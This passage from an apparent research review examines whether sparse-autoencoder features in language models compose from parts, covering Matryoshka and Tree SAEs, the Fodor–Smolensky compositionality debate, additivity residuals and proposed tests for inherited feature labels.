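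Shafran and colleagues then tested whether parents generally promote the same tokens as their children. They collected 873 sentences about objects and their components, such as a car and its tyres, and factorised the activations twice, into 500 features and then 200. For every parent with at least two children, they amplified the parent and each child separately and recorded which tokens each one promoted. *Coverage* is the share of the children's top ten tokens that also appear in the parent's top 50.

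| Model | Parents tested | Coverage by the real parent | Coverage by a random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 46% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 37% | 0% |

Each parent's children promoted almost entirely different tokens from one another, so a parent couldn't score well by matching just one child. Shafran and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that the hierarchy is part of the model. They suggest that feature splitting in SAEs may reflect how the model builds specific features from general ones rather than an accident of training.

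The random comparison is too weak a test to establish this. The second factorisation chooses parents whose mixtures rebuild the children, so some similarity in their effects is likely from the start. A stricter comparison would fit parents to randomly assembled groups of features and measure the parents' coverage. The experiment on weekdays is better evidence, because the core and the exclusive neurons had clearly different effects. Even with the real parents, more than half of the children's tokens were missing from their parents' lists, so a child is more than a variation on its parent.

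### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Another response is to make the dictionary hierarchical from the beginning. A *Matryoshka SAE* has to rebuild the activations several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include it. The first latents must therefore be useful without the later ones, which makes them less likely to leave gaps. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, this substantially reduces splitting, absorption and composition, but some latents are still redundant or composed.

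A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which general latent is the parent of a specific one. Researchers usually treat a latent as the parent if it fires whenever the specific latent fires. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) shows that this rule finds false parents. For example, one latent fires mainly on words such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. It also fires weakly whenever another latent fires on "Republican" or "Democrat", so the rule counts it as the political latent's parent. Another latent fires on about 20% of all tokens and has no recognisable meaning, but the rule counts it as the parent of many unrelated latents.

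Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires and take the probe's direction, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score of a pair is

min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the decoder vectors. A high score requires both latents to point towards the child's concept, so both help to reconstruct it. The time latent has a high score with latents for more specific uses of time words and a low one with the political latent.

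The Tree SAE assigns each latent a parent during training and sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active. It is also trained to reconstruct the network's activations at every level of the tree, so parents must contribute to the reconstruction before their children are added. From time to time, training moves children that have stopped firing to parents whose reconstruction needs more improvement.

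The gate lets a child fire only when its parent does, so "short" couldn't silence "starts with S" if it were a child of that latent. But each latent has only one parent, and many compounds need several. A tree can put "red triangle" under "red" or "triangle", but not both. The word "short" has the same problem, since it starts with S, is an adjective and concerns length.

On GPT-2 Small, more of the Tree SAE's parent–child pairs met both conditions than those of the other SAEs, but the comparison favours the Tree SAE because it is trained to meet them. It did about as well as a Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting and slightly worse on composition. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that they divide up the parent's cases. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs in the tree still fail the second condition and that many latents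 are dead.

### Are there true parts to find?

The work on absorption gives the best reason to think that better training will recover the true parts. In the toy model, the parts existed, and the SAE missed one because of a known flaw in its objective. The letter S is also a clear example of a part in a real model, since the model can use it for spelling and a linear probe can find it. On this view, the failures of current dictionaries are weak evidence about whether the model has definite parts.

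The distillation experiment looks for a stable set directly. It trained Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B for seven cycles. After each cycle, it ranked the most general latents by their estimated effect on the model's next-token loss and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. The encoder vectors of these latents carried over unchanged to the next cycle, and everything else was reinitialized. 197 latents survived the last two selections. They stayed useful when the rest of the dictionary changed, which is some evidence of stability. But their encoder vectors were carried over between cycles, so the experiment doesn't show that independent training runs would find the same 197.

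In a 2024 post, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith questioned the underlying assumptions that each feature has a single meaning regardless of context and that a list of features can account for everything a network computes. Smith doesn't dispute that networks represent many features as directions. But if a feature's meaning depends on context, a compound can't inherit a fixed meaning from its parts, and if a list of features can't account for everything, some compounds have no complete list of parts.

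An example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how the second claim could fail. A programmer remarked that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This described the program's play usefully and accurately, but no line of its code represented the rule. The tendency came from the combined effect of many other rules. A language model may have similar tendencies, and a search for the feature behind one of them would find either nothing or a latent that merely correlates with it.

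The days of the week show how a feature's list of parts could be undetermined even when its representation is well understood. Earlier work cited by Shafran and colleagues found that GPT-2 arranges the days in a circle. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, such as the cosine and sine of an angle, but we can rotate the axes without changing the circle. No choice of axes is more correct than another, and neither axis stands for anything a person would name. An SAE could describe the same circle with seven latents, one for each day. The neuron groups suggest a third list, with a common core and additions for each day. These descriptions concern different parts of the network and may all be accurate, but they would give "Tuesday" different components.

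Six latents and nine latents rebuild the coloured shapes equally well, so better reconstruction can't settle the dispute. Removing a proposed part from a compound, as Chanin and colleagues did with the letter in "short", would be more informative. For example, researchers could remove the "German" direction from the Einstein latent and ask the model about Einstein's nationality and work. If only the answers about nationality changed, and the same removal had the same effect in latents for other Germans, "German" would be a part the model uses. If the removal also damaged what the model wrote about relativity, or had a different effect in each latent, the meta-latent would be little more than a convenient way to compress the decoder vectors.

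The opposite experiment would test whether the list of parts is complete. Researchers could remove all of Einstein's meta-latents from the decoder vector and amplify what remains. If the model still wrote about Einstein in particular, the compound would have content that isn't in any of its listed parts.

Both experiments would have to cover many compounds and use dictionaries of different sizes, trained independently with no latents copied between them. If there are true parts, the ones that pass the removal test should recur across these dictionaries, and more reliably as training methods improve. If the parts that pass keep changing with the dictionary, any label inherited from them would have to include which dictionary it came from. A simpler check is whether the latents that are active on "triangle" remain active when the text says "red triangle".

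## Do the meanings of the parts add up to the meaning of the whole?

Knowing that a feature is built from "pet" and "fish" is enough to label it only if some rule leads from those two meanings to the compound's meaning. The *principle of compositionality* is the claim that such a rule exists, so that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The rule doesn't have to add the meanings together, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same parts but different meanings because the order differs.

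Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, distinguish two readings of the principle. It can be a claim about meaning itself, or a psychological claim that people understand a sentence by working out its meaning from its parts. They illustrate the difference with a tiny language described by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. A speaker could understand all 100 by knowing the 20 words and a rule for joining them, or by memorising each sentence separately. To find out which, Evans proposed teaching the speaker a new name in one sentence and checking whether they understand it in others.

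The claim that a compound feature inherits its meaning from its parts has the same two versions. The label "pet fish" might follow correctly from the labels "pet" and "fish" even if the network learned about pet fish separately. That would be enough for a labelling method, but it wouldn't support the claim that the feature means "pet fish" *because* of its parts.

Compositionality also conflicts with some views that define meaning by use. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected compositionality because he thought a word's use varies too much with context for the word to contribute the same thing to every sentence. Labels based on a feature's effects have the same weakness when those effects depend on which other features are active.

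### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used compositionality to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this of a system that stores thoughts as structured symbols, because both thoughts use the same symbols in different positions. But nothing about neural networks in general prevents one from having a unit for the first thought and none for the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could imitate a symbol system, but they thought the explanation of the mind would then lie in the symbols.

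Paul Smolensky replied that networks can have parts in a looser sense. Suppose a network represents a cup of coffee with small features such as "upright container", "porcelain surface", "finger-sized handle", "hot liquid", "burnt smell" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". Removing the features of an empty cup leaves the last three, which are the network's representation of coffee. Removing the features of an empty can from those of a can of coffee also leaves the burnt smell, but with features for dry granules packed into a cylinder. The two representations of coffee are similar but not identical.

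Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that parts whose content shifts with context can't explain why people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". On their view, the two abilities are connected because "John" means the same in both sentences. Smolensky had also proposed a stricter scheme, based on products of vectors, in which the parts keep their content. Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a network in this scheme holds only the combined vector, so the parts aren't there as separate states and can't cause anything. The same vector can also be split into parts in endlessly many ways, and it isn't obvious why the network's behaviour should depend on one split rather than another.

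Language models now do many things that philosophers once thought required compositional processing, but Russin and colleagues ask whether they do so through useful but imperfect heuristics. The old dispute leaves two testable questions about compound features: whether a part stays the same across contexts, and whether the network's behaviour follows the parts that an SAE finds.

### Typical pets, typical fish and pet fish

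Even stable meanings may not combine if the parts' labels describe typical examples. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out in 1981 that a guppy is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Fodor and Ernest Lepore later used this example to argue that concepts can't be *prototypes*, which are summaries of typical cases, because prototypes don't combine the way concepts do.

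Labels based on a feature's strongest inputs can fail in the same way. Suppose one latent's strongest inputs are all about dogs and cats, and another's are about trout and salmon. The labels "dogs and cats" and "trout and salmon" don't combine into a meaningful label. A good label writer might generalise to "pets" and "fish", but the examples don't guarantee that either latent fires on a guppy.

There is also a problem for the network. Suppose the latents do fire on guppies, but weakly:

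| Input | "Pet" latent | "Fish" latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Guppy | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Trout | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A unit that adds the two latents and applies a threshold can't detect pet fish, because the dog and the trout pass any threshold that the guppy passes. Changing the weights doesn't help. The unit must stay off when both latents are inactive, so its threshold θ can't be negative. It must also stay off for the dog and the trout, so neither weight can be more than θ/9. The guppy then gives at most 3θ/9 + 4θ/9 = 7θ/9, which isn't enough to turn the unit on. The network would need other components, such as a latent that fires equally on all pets.

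It is unclear whether latents usually rank inputs by typicality in this way. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared the set of latents active on a category word, such as "bird", with the sets active on its members. For most categories, the overlap had almost no relation to how typical people judged the members to be, so the latents for "robin" did not reliably overlap more with those for "bird" than the latents for "penguin" did. Similarity between the original activations also had almost no relation to typicality. But overlap depends only on which latents fire, so it can't show whether a single latent fires more strongly on typical members.

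Labels that cover a latent's whole range of inputs would solve the guppy problem, since a guppy is both a pet and a fish. They wouldn't solve cases like "small elephant" or "toy gun", since a small elephant is not a small thing and a toy gun is not a gun.

### What a sum of features leaves out

Adding vectors can also lose the relations between things. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck on top of a capybara. If a network represents the scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, it gets the same result when the capybara is on top of the duck. The same problem arises with the red circle and blue square, where the sum doesn't record which shape has which colour.

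*Matrix binding* is one solution. The network transforms each vector according to its role before adding them:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the animal on top, y is the animal underneath, and A and B are fixed matrices. Suppose "duck" is (1, 0), "capybara" is (0, 1), A copies its input into the first two of four entries, and B copies its input into the last two. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0). In a space with many dimensions, A and B can instead be random rotations, which keep the two roles apart with a little interference, even though the roles share entries. Wattenberg and Viégas note that attention layers do something similar, since each head moves information between tokens through its own matrix.

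If a network uses matrix binding, an SAE will probably find one latent for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates *echo features*. Both latents would fire on texts about ducks, so a researcher could easily label both "duck". A compound feature that inherited one of these labels would then be labeled "duck and capybara", which leaves out which animal is on top.

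Echo features can also have different effects from the original features. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to each token. Toxic content then has two directions, one for the current token and one for the previous token. A probe could predict toxic text from either, but suppressing the direction for the previous token might do little if the model relies mainly on the direction for the current token. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this may be one reason why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often not the best for controlling it.

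A network can also record a relation across several tokens. One token might carry the position of another, like a pointer in a computer program, or two tokens might carry matching markers, like database records with the same ID. Wattenberg and Viégas cite studies that found signs of both in language models. Markers are a particular problem for inheritance because they only have to match within one text and could be effectively random from one text to the next. The compound's meaning would then depend on a marker that has no content for a label to describe.

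Smolensky's stricter scheme combines two vectors by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other:

r = xyᵀ

This table of products preserves order, and anyone who knows y can recover x from it, since ry = ‖y‖²x. But vectors with n entries produce a table with n² entries, so later versions compress it back to n entries. The number of possible features also grows quickly, since a thousand features have a million ordered pairs, each of which could look like a separate feature. Wattenberg and Viégas point to a small language model in which researchers found one feature for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. A rarer pair, such as "inspiring" with "architecture", might not occur often enough for an SAE to learn it.

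The evidence that trained networks use products like these is mixed, and Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural. Every scheme here still satisfies the principle of compositionality, because the parts and their arrangement determine the whole. But in each scheme, a list of active latents labelled "duck" and "capybara" leaves out the arrangement.

### Shovels and yellow shovels

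A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents worked like items on a list, adding "yellow" to a text about a shovel should activate some new latents and leave the old ones active. Nikolai Bolik and colleagues tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with 200 nouns and five adjectives for each. They put each noun into the sentence "This is a …", added the adjectives one at a time, and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself.

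When adjectives were added, typically 20% to 60% of the latents that fired on the noun alone stopped firing. This share rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. In deep layers, a single adjective stopped about half of them from firing. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss. The trends were broadly similar in eight models, from GPT-2 Small to a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters.

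This is strong evidence that the set of active latents is unstable, but it may overstate how much the *content* changes, for several reasons:

- The comparison treats every latent as entirely different from every other. If a latent for shovels goes silent and a nearly identical one replaces it, the first still counts as lost.
- Some lost latents may never have been about shovels. A latent for a noun that directly follows "a" would go silent when an adjective comes between them, which might help explain why the first adjective matters most. Comparing "This is a shovel" with "This is a, well, shovel" would help to measure this.
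- The SAEs for GPT-2 allow only a fixed number of active latents, so every new one forces another out.

The researchers also checked whether SAEs can pass this kind of test. They made artificial activations by adding up known directions, trained SAEs on them, and compared the latents for a pair of features with the latents for each feature alone. With 50 dimensions and up to 100 features, the overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. With 1,000 dimensions, narrow SAEs did badly, but SAEs with enough latents reached a high overlap, in one case with fewer latents than features.

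The toy result shows that training an SAE doesn't always produce unstable sets. But the toy activations were constructed as sums, so the result can't show whether a language model's activation for "yellow shovel" is the sum of one for "yellow" and one for "shovel". The failure in real models could come from the SAE, the model, or both.

### Where the lost latents go

When the researchers applied the same SAE to the activations of earlier layers, they found that about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model had already fired there, usually on the noun. About 80% of these had an input close to zero on the noun, so they had faded rather than been pushed far below their thresholds. In Mistral 7B, however, nearly all the lost latents had clearly negative inputs.

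One possible cause is interference. Latent directions overlap, so adding "yellow" could push some shovel latents below their thresholds. To simulate this, the researchers added random mixtures of latent directions to the bare noun's activation, scaling each mixture to the activation's length. In the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive amounts of each direction silenced a similar share of latents in some layers. But these losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, while the losses from real adjectives increased with depth. Interference may contribute, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern. At that length, the mixtures also probably change the activation more than one adjective does.

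Absorption is another possible cause. A latent for "yellow shovel" might fire in place of the general latent for shovels, just as the latent for "short" fires in place of the one for words that start with S. The researchers doubt that this is the main cause, because the Gemma SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, and their losses resembled those of other SAEs. This test is indirect, since the other SAEs were trained on different models and Matryoshka training doesn't eliminate absorption. A better test would compare Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs on the same model, then check whether the latents that appear with the adjective contain the directions of the ones that disappear.

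### The additivity residual

The second question is how well the effects of single latents on a network's behaviour predict their joint effect. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each text, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. They removed various subsets from the activation, left everything else unchanged, and let the model continue. For each subset, they measured some behaviour, such as how strongly the model preferred the correct form of a verb.

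Let g(S) be the behaviour when the latents in the set S remain. An additive prediction a(S) starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount for each latent that remains. The *additivity residual* is the share of the behaviour's variance that the best such prediction leaves unexplained:

R₁ = E[(g(S) − a(S))²] / Var(g(S))

E is the average over all subsets, with every subset equally likely. Two latents are enough to show how it works:

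| Behaviour | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For AND, the average is 1/4 and the variance is 3/16. The best additive prediction is −1/4 when neither latent is present, 1/4 when only one is, and 3/4 when both are. Each prediction is off by 1/4, so the mean squared error is 1/16, which leaves 1/3 of the variance unexplained. For exclusive or, each latent raises the behaviour when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present. Its average effect is zero, so the best additive prediction is always 1/2 and explains none of the variance.

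AND and OR have the same residual, so the residual alone can't show which rule combines the parts. The *pairwise interaction* can:

g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither)

The interaction between two binary inputs is the effect of turning both on minus the sum of the effects of turning each on alone. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for exclusive or. If we fit a model with a term for each pair of latents, a positive term means the two latents reinforce each other, and a negative term means they substitute for each other.

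The residual also differs between the two car detectors. If we treat a detector's output as the behaviour, the residual is 0.57 for the detector that needs all three parts but only 0.03 for the one that needs only one, because the second detector's output rises almost in proportion to the number of parts. This difference depends on what we measure. If we record only whether the second detector fires, its residual is also 0.57.

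### How nearly the effects add in language models

Ma and colleagues measured six behaviours, such as copying a name, choosing a pronoun and recalling a fact, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the median residual ranged from about 0.015 to 0.08, so adding up the effects of single latents explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variance.

These measurements came from fairly late layers. In earlier layers, the effects usually added less well. For recalling facts in Mistral-7B, the residual was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 24. This is partly because a late activation has fewer layers left to pass through. If those remaining layers were exactly linear over the range tested, the residual would be zero for any set of parts. In eight of nine settings, the residual also fell when the researchers removed only half of each latent's contribution,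 as we would expect, because a smooth function is closer to linear over a shorter distance.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the latents themselves made a difference by comparing them with arbitrary vectors. They used a random rotation to mix the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors with the same total and the same subspace. The SAE's latents had a lower residual than the rotated vectors in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the rotated vectors. In one setting the two were nearly tied, at 0.065 and 0.066.

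This bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. The activation is a single vector that can be split in infinitely many ways, yet the network's behaviour matches the SAE's decomposition more closely than random ones. But random rotations are a weak comparison. Even they had median residuals below 0.18, though nobody would expect a random mixture of 16 features to mean anything, so a low residual doesn't show that the parts have clear meanings. Latents from SAEs of other sizes would be a harder comparison, because they divide the same activations into different but plausible parts.

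The researchers then added a term for each pair of latents. They tested both models on subsets they hadn't used for fitting and correlated the predicted order of the subsets with the real order. The average correlation rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959, and the correlation improved in all 18 settings. A model with 120 pairwise terms also did better than models with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms, so the gain didn't come just from having more terms. For these behaviours, additive predictions were already good, and the pairwise terms corrected much of the remaining error.

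Steering was a much harder case. The researchers took 16 published latent directions for improving Llama's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They added 1,024 combinations of these directions and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions. The additive model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.5874 with the actual order of the combinations, and its residual was 0.64. Including terms for pairs of directions raised the correlation to 0.7790 and lowered the residual to 0.39.

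There are three reasons for the difference. Each direction acts at a different layer, so adding an early one changes the activations that later ones are added to. Accuracy also changes in steps, because a small push either changes the model's chosen answer or has no effect on the score. And the latents in the first experiment were already active together in a real text, whereas steering can produce combinations that no text would. Pairwise terms didn't help in every subject, and they made the predicted order slightly worse in four (economics, engineering, law and mathematics).

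### Why both results can hold

Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active in two different texts and found that up to 60% of a noun's latents disappear when an adjective is added. Ma and colleagues removed some of the latents active in one text and found that the latents' effects are nearly additive. These results are compatible because the two teams asked different questions.

Suppose three latents fire on "shovel" and raise the logit of "dig" by 2, 1 and 1. On "yellow shovel", the third does not fire, and a new latent raises the logit by 0.5. Within each text, the contributions add exactly, to 4 and to 3.5, so the additivity residual is zero. But anyone who predicted the effect of "yellow shovel" by adding something for "yellow" to the contributions of the three shovel latents would wrongly include the third.

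Conversely, the list of parts can stay the same even when their effects don't add. In "not happy", all the latents for "happy" might remain active while "not" reverses their effect.

Inheritance needs both kinds of stability, and current evidence supports the second more strongly than the first, at least in late layers. Neither study measures whether labels combine. *Beyond a Bag of Features* scores the labels of lost latents one at a time, and they scored slightly lower than the labels of latents that stayed active, though the difference was small compared with the spread. It doesn't compare the label of a whole with the labels of its parts. Ma and colleagues don't use labels, and the meanings of two latents might not add up even if their effects on a verb add perfectly.

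### A separate code for combinations?

If the meanings of the parts don't add up to the meaning of the whole, the network might encode the missing content separately. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that the same activations hold two codes, one for which concepts are present and one for how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis", and neither result follows from adding a fixed meaning of "surprise" to the meaning of the other word.

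Claflin extends an SAE with two additional components that help it rebuild the activations. One is a weighted sum of the latents. The other is based on products of pairs of latents:

Σ zᵢzⱼ(vᵢ ∘ vⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

where zᵢ is the activation of latent i, vᵢ is a short vector learned for it, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A product is zero unless both latents are active, so this part can represent what "surprise" and "birthday" contribute only together.

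In a language model with three billion parameters, training all the parts together reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162. Claflin also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Together, the additional components reduced an error measure based on this change by 51.9%. The weighted sum alone reduced it by 50.9% and the products alone by 8.6%, so the products added only about one percentage point to the sum's reduction.

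That is weak support for a separate code. An ordinary SAE decoder also computes a weighted sum of latents, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on how concepts combine. Claflin acknowledges that much larger SAEs might learn some of the same combinations. The additional components also contain about a third of the system's parameters, so the fair comparison is with a plain SAE of the same total size.

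The best evidence for the products is an experiment on their effects. Claflin trained a second SAE on the part of the system that handles products and found a feature that responded differently to the four combinations of formal or casual and emotional or neutral text. Changing this feature altered the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that the two properties didn't explain separately (p = 0.027). Changing the weighted sum had no such effect. The theory predicts this kind of interaction, but the result comes from one feature selected out of 7,500, in one model, and its p-value would not remain significant after much correction for other choices.

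The inputs that most strongly activated the features in this second SAE were mostly words such as "that" or closing brackets, which gave no useful labels. Claflin infers that features for combinations need a different method of interpretation. They may, but features with no coherent meaning would produce the same result. The small contribution of the products fits Ma and colleagues' finding that single latents explain most of the variation in ordinary tasks, though one study rebuilds activations and the other predicts behaviour.

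### Testing an inherited label

A direct test would compare inherited labels with what compounds do. Researchers could choose latents whose component features they can trace through the weights. One writer would label each component from inputs across its whole range of activations, without seeing any text selected for the compound. A second writer would then label the compound using only those labels, the connection weights, the compound's bias and each component's usual strength. WeightLens labels wouldn't be enough for this test because they never mean more than "any of these tokens".

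The test would compare three labels for the compound: one inherited from its parts, one written from the inputs that activate it most strongly, and one inherited from the parts of a randomly chosen compound. The third would show how well a vague label can score. A judge would use each label to predict the compound's activation on new texts, and the score would weight errors equally whether the compound activates strongly, weakly or not at all.

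The choice of texts matters most. For a compound built from "duck" and "capybara", the texts should include ducks alone, capybaras alone, both animals together, and each animal on top of the other. As Evans suggests, some should combine parts that never occurred together in the labelling data. A label that states the right rule should still predict the activation on these texts, but one that only summarises familiar examples may not.

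For every compound, researchers should also measure how many of its component latents stop activating when the parts appear together, and the additivity residual of the compound's own activation. If inherited labels fail mainly where latents stop activating, researchers need a dictionary with more stable parts. If the labels fail mainly where the residual is high, they need to better describe how the parts interact, and pairwise terms could help. If the labels fail even where the parts are stable and their effects add, the meanings of the parts don't determine the meaning of the whole.
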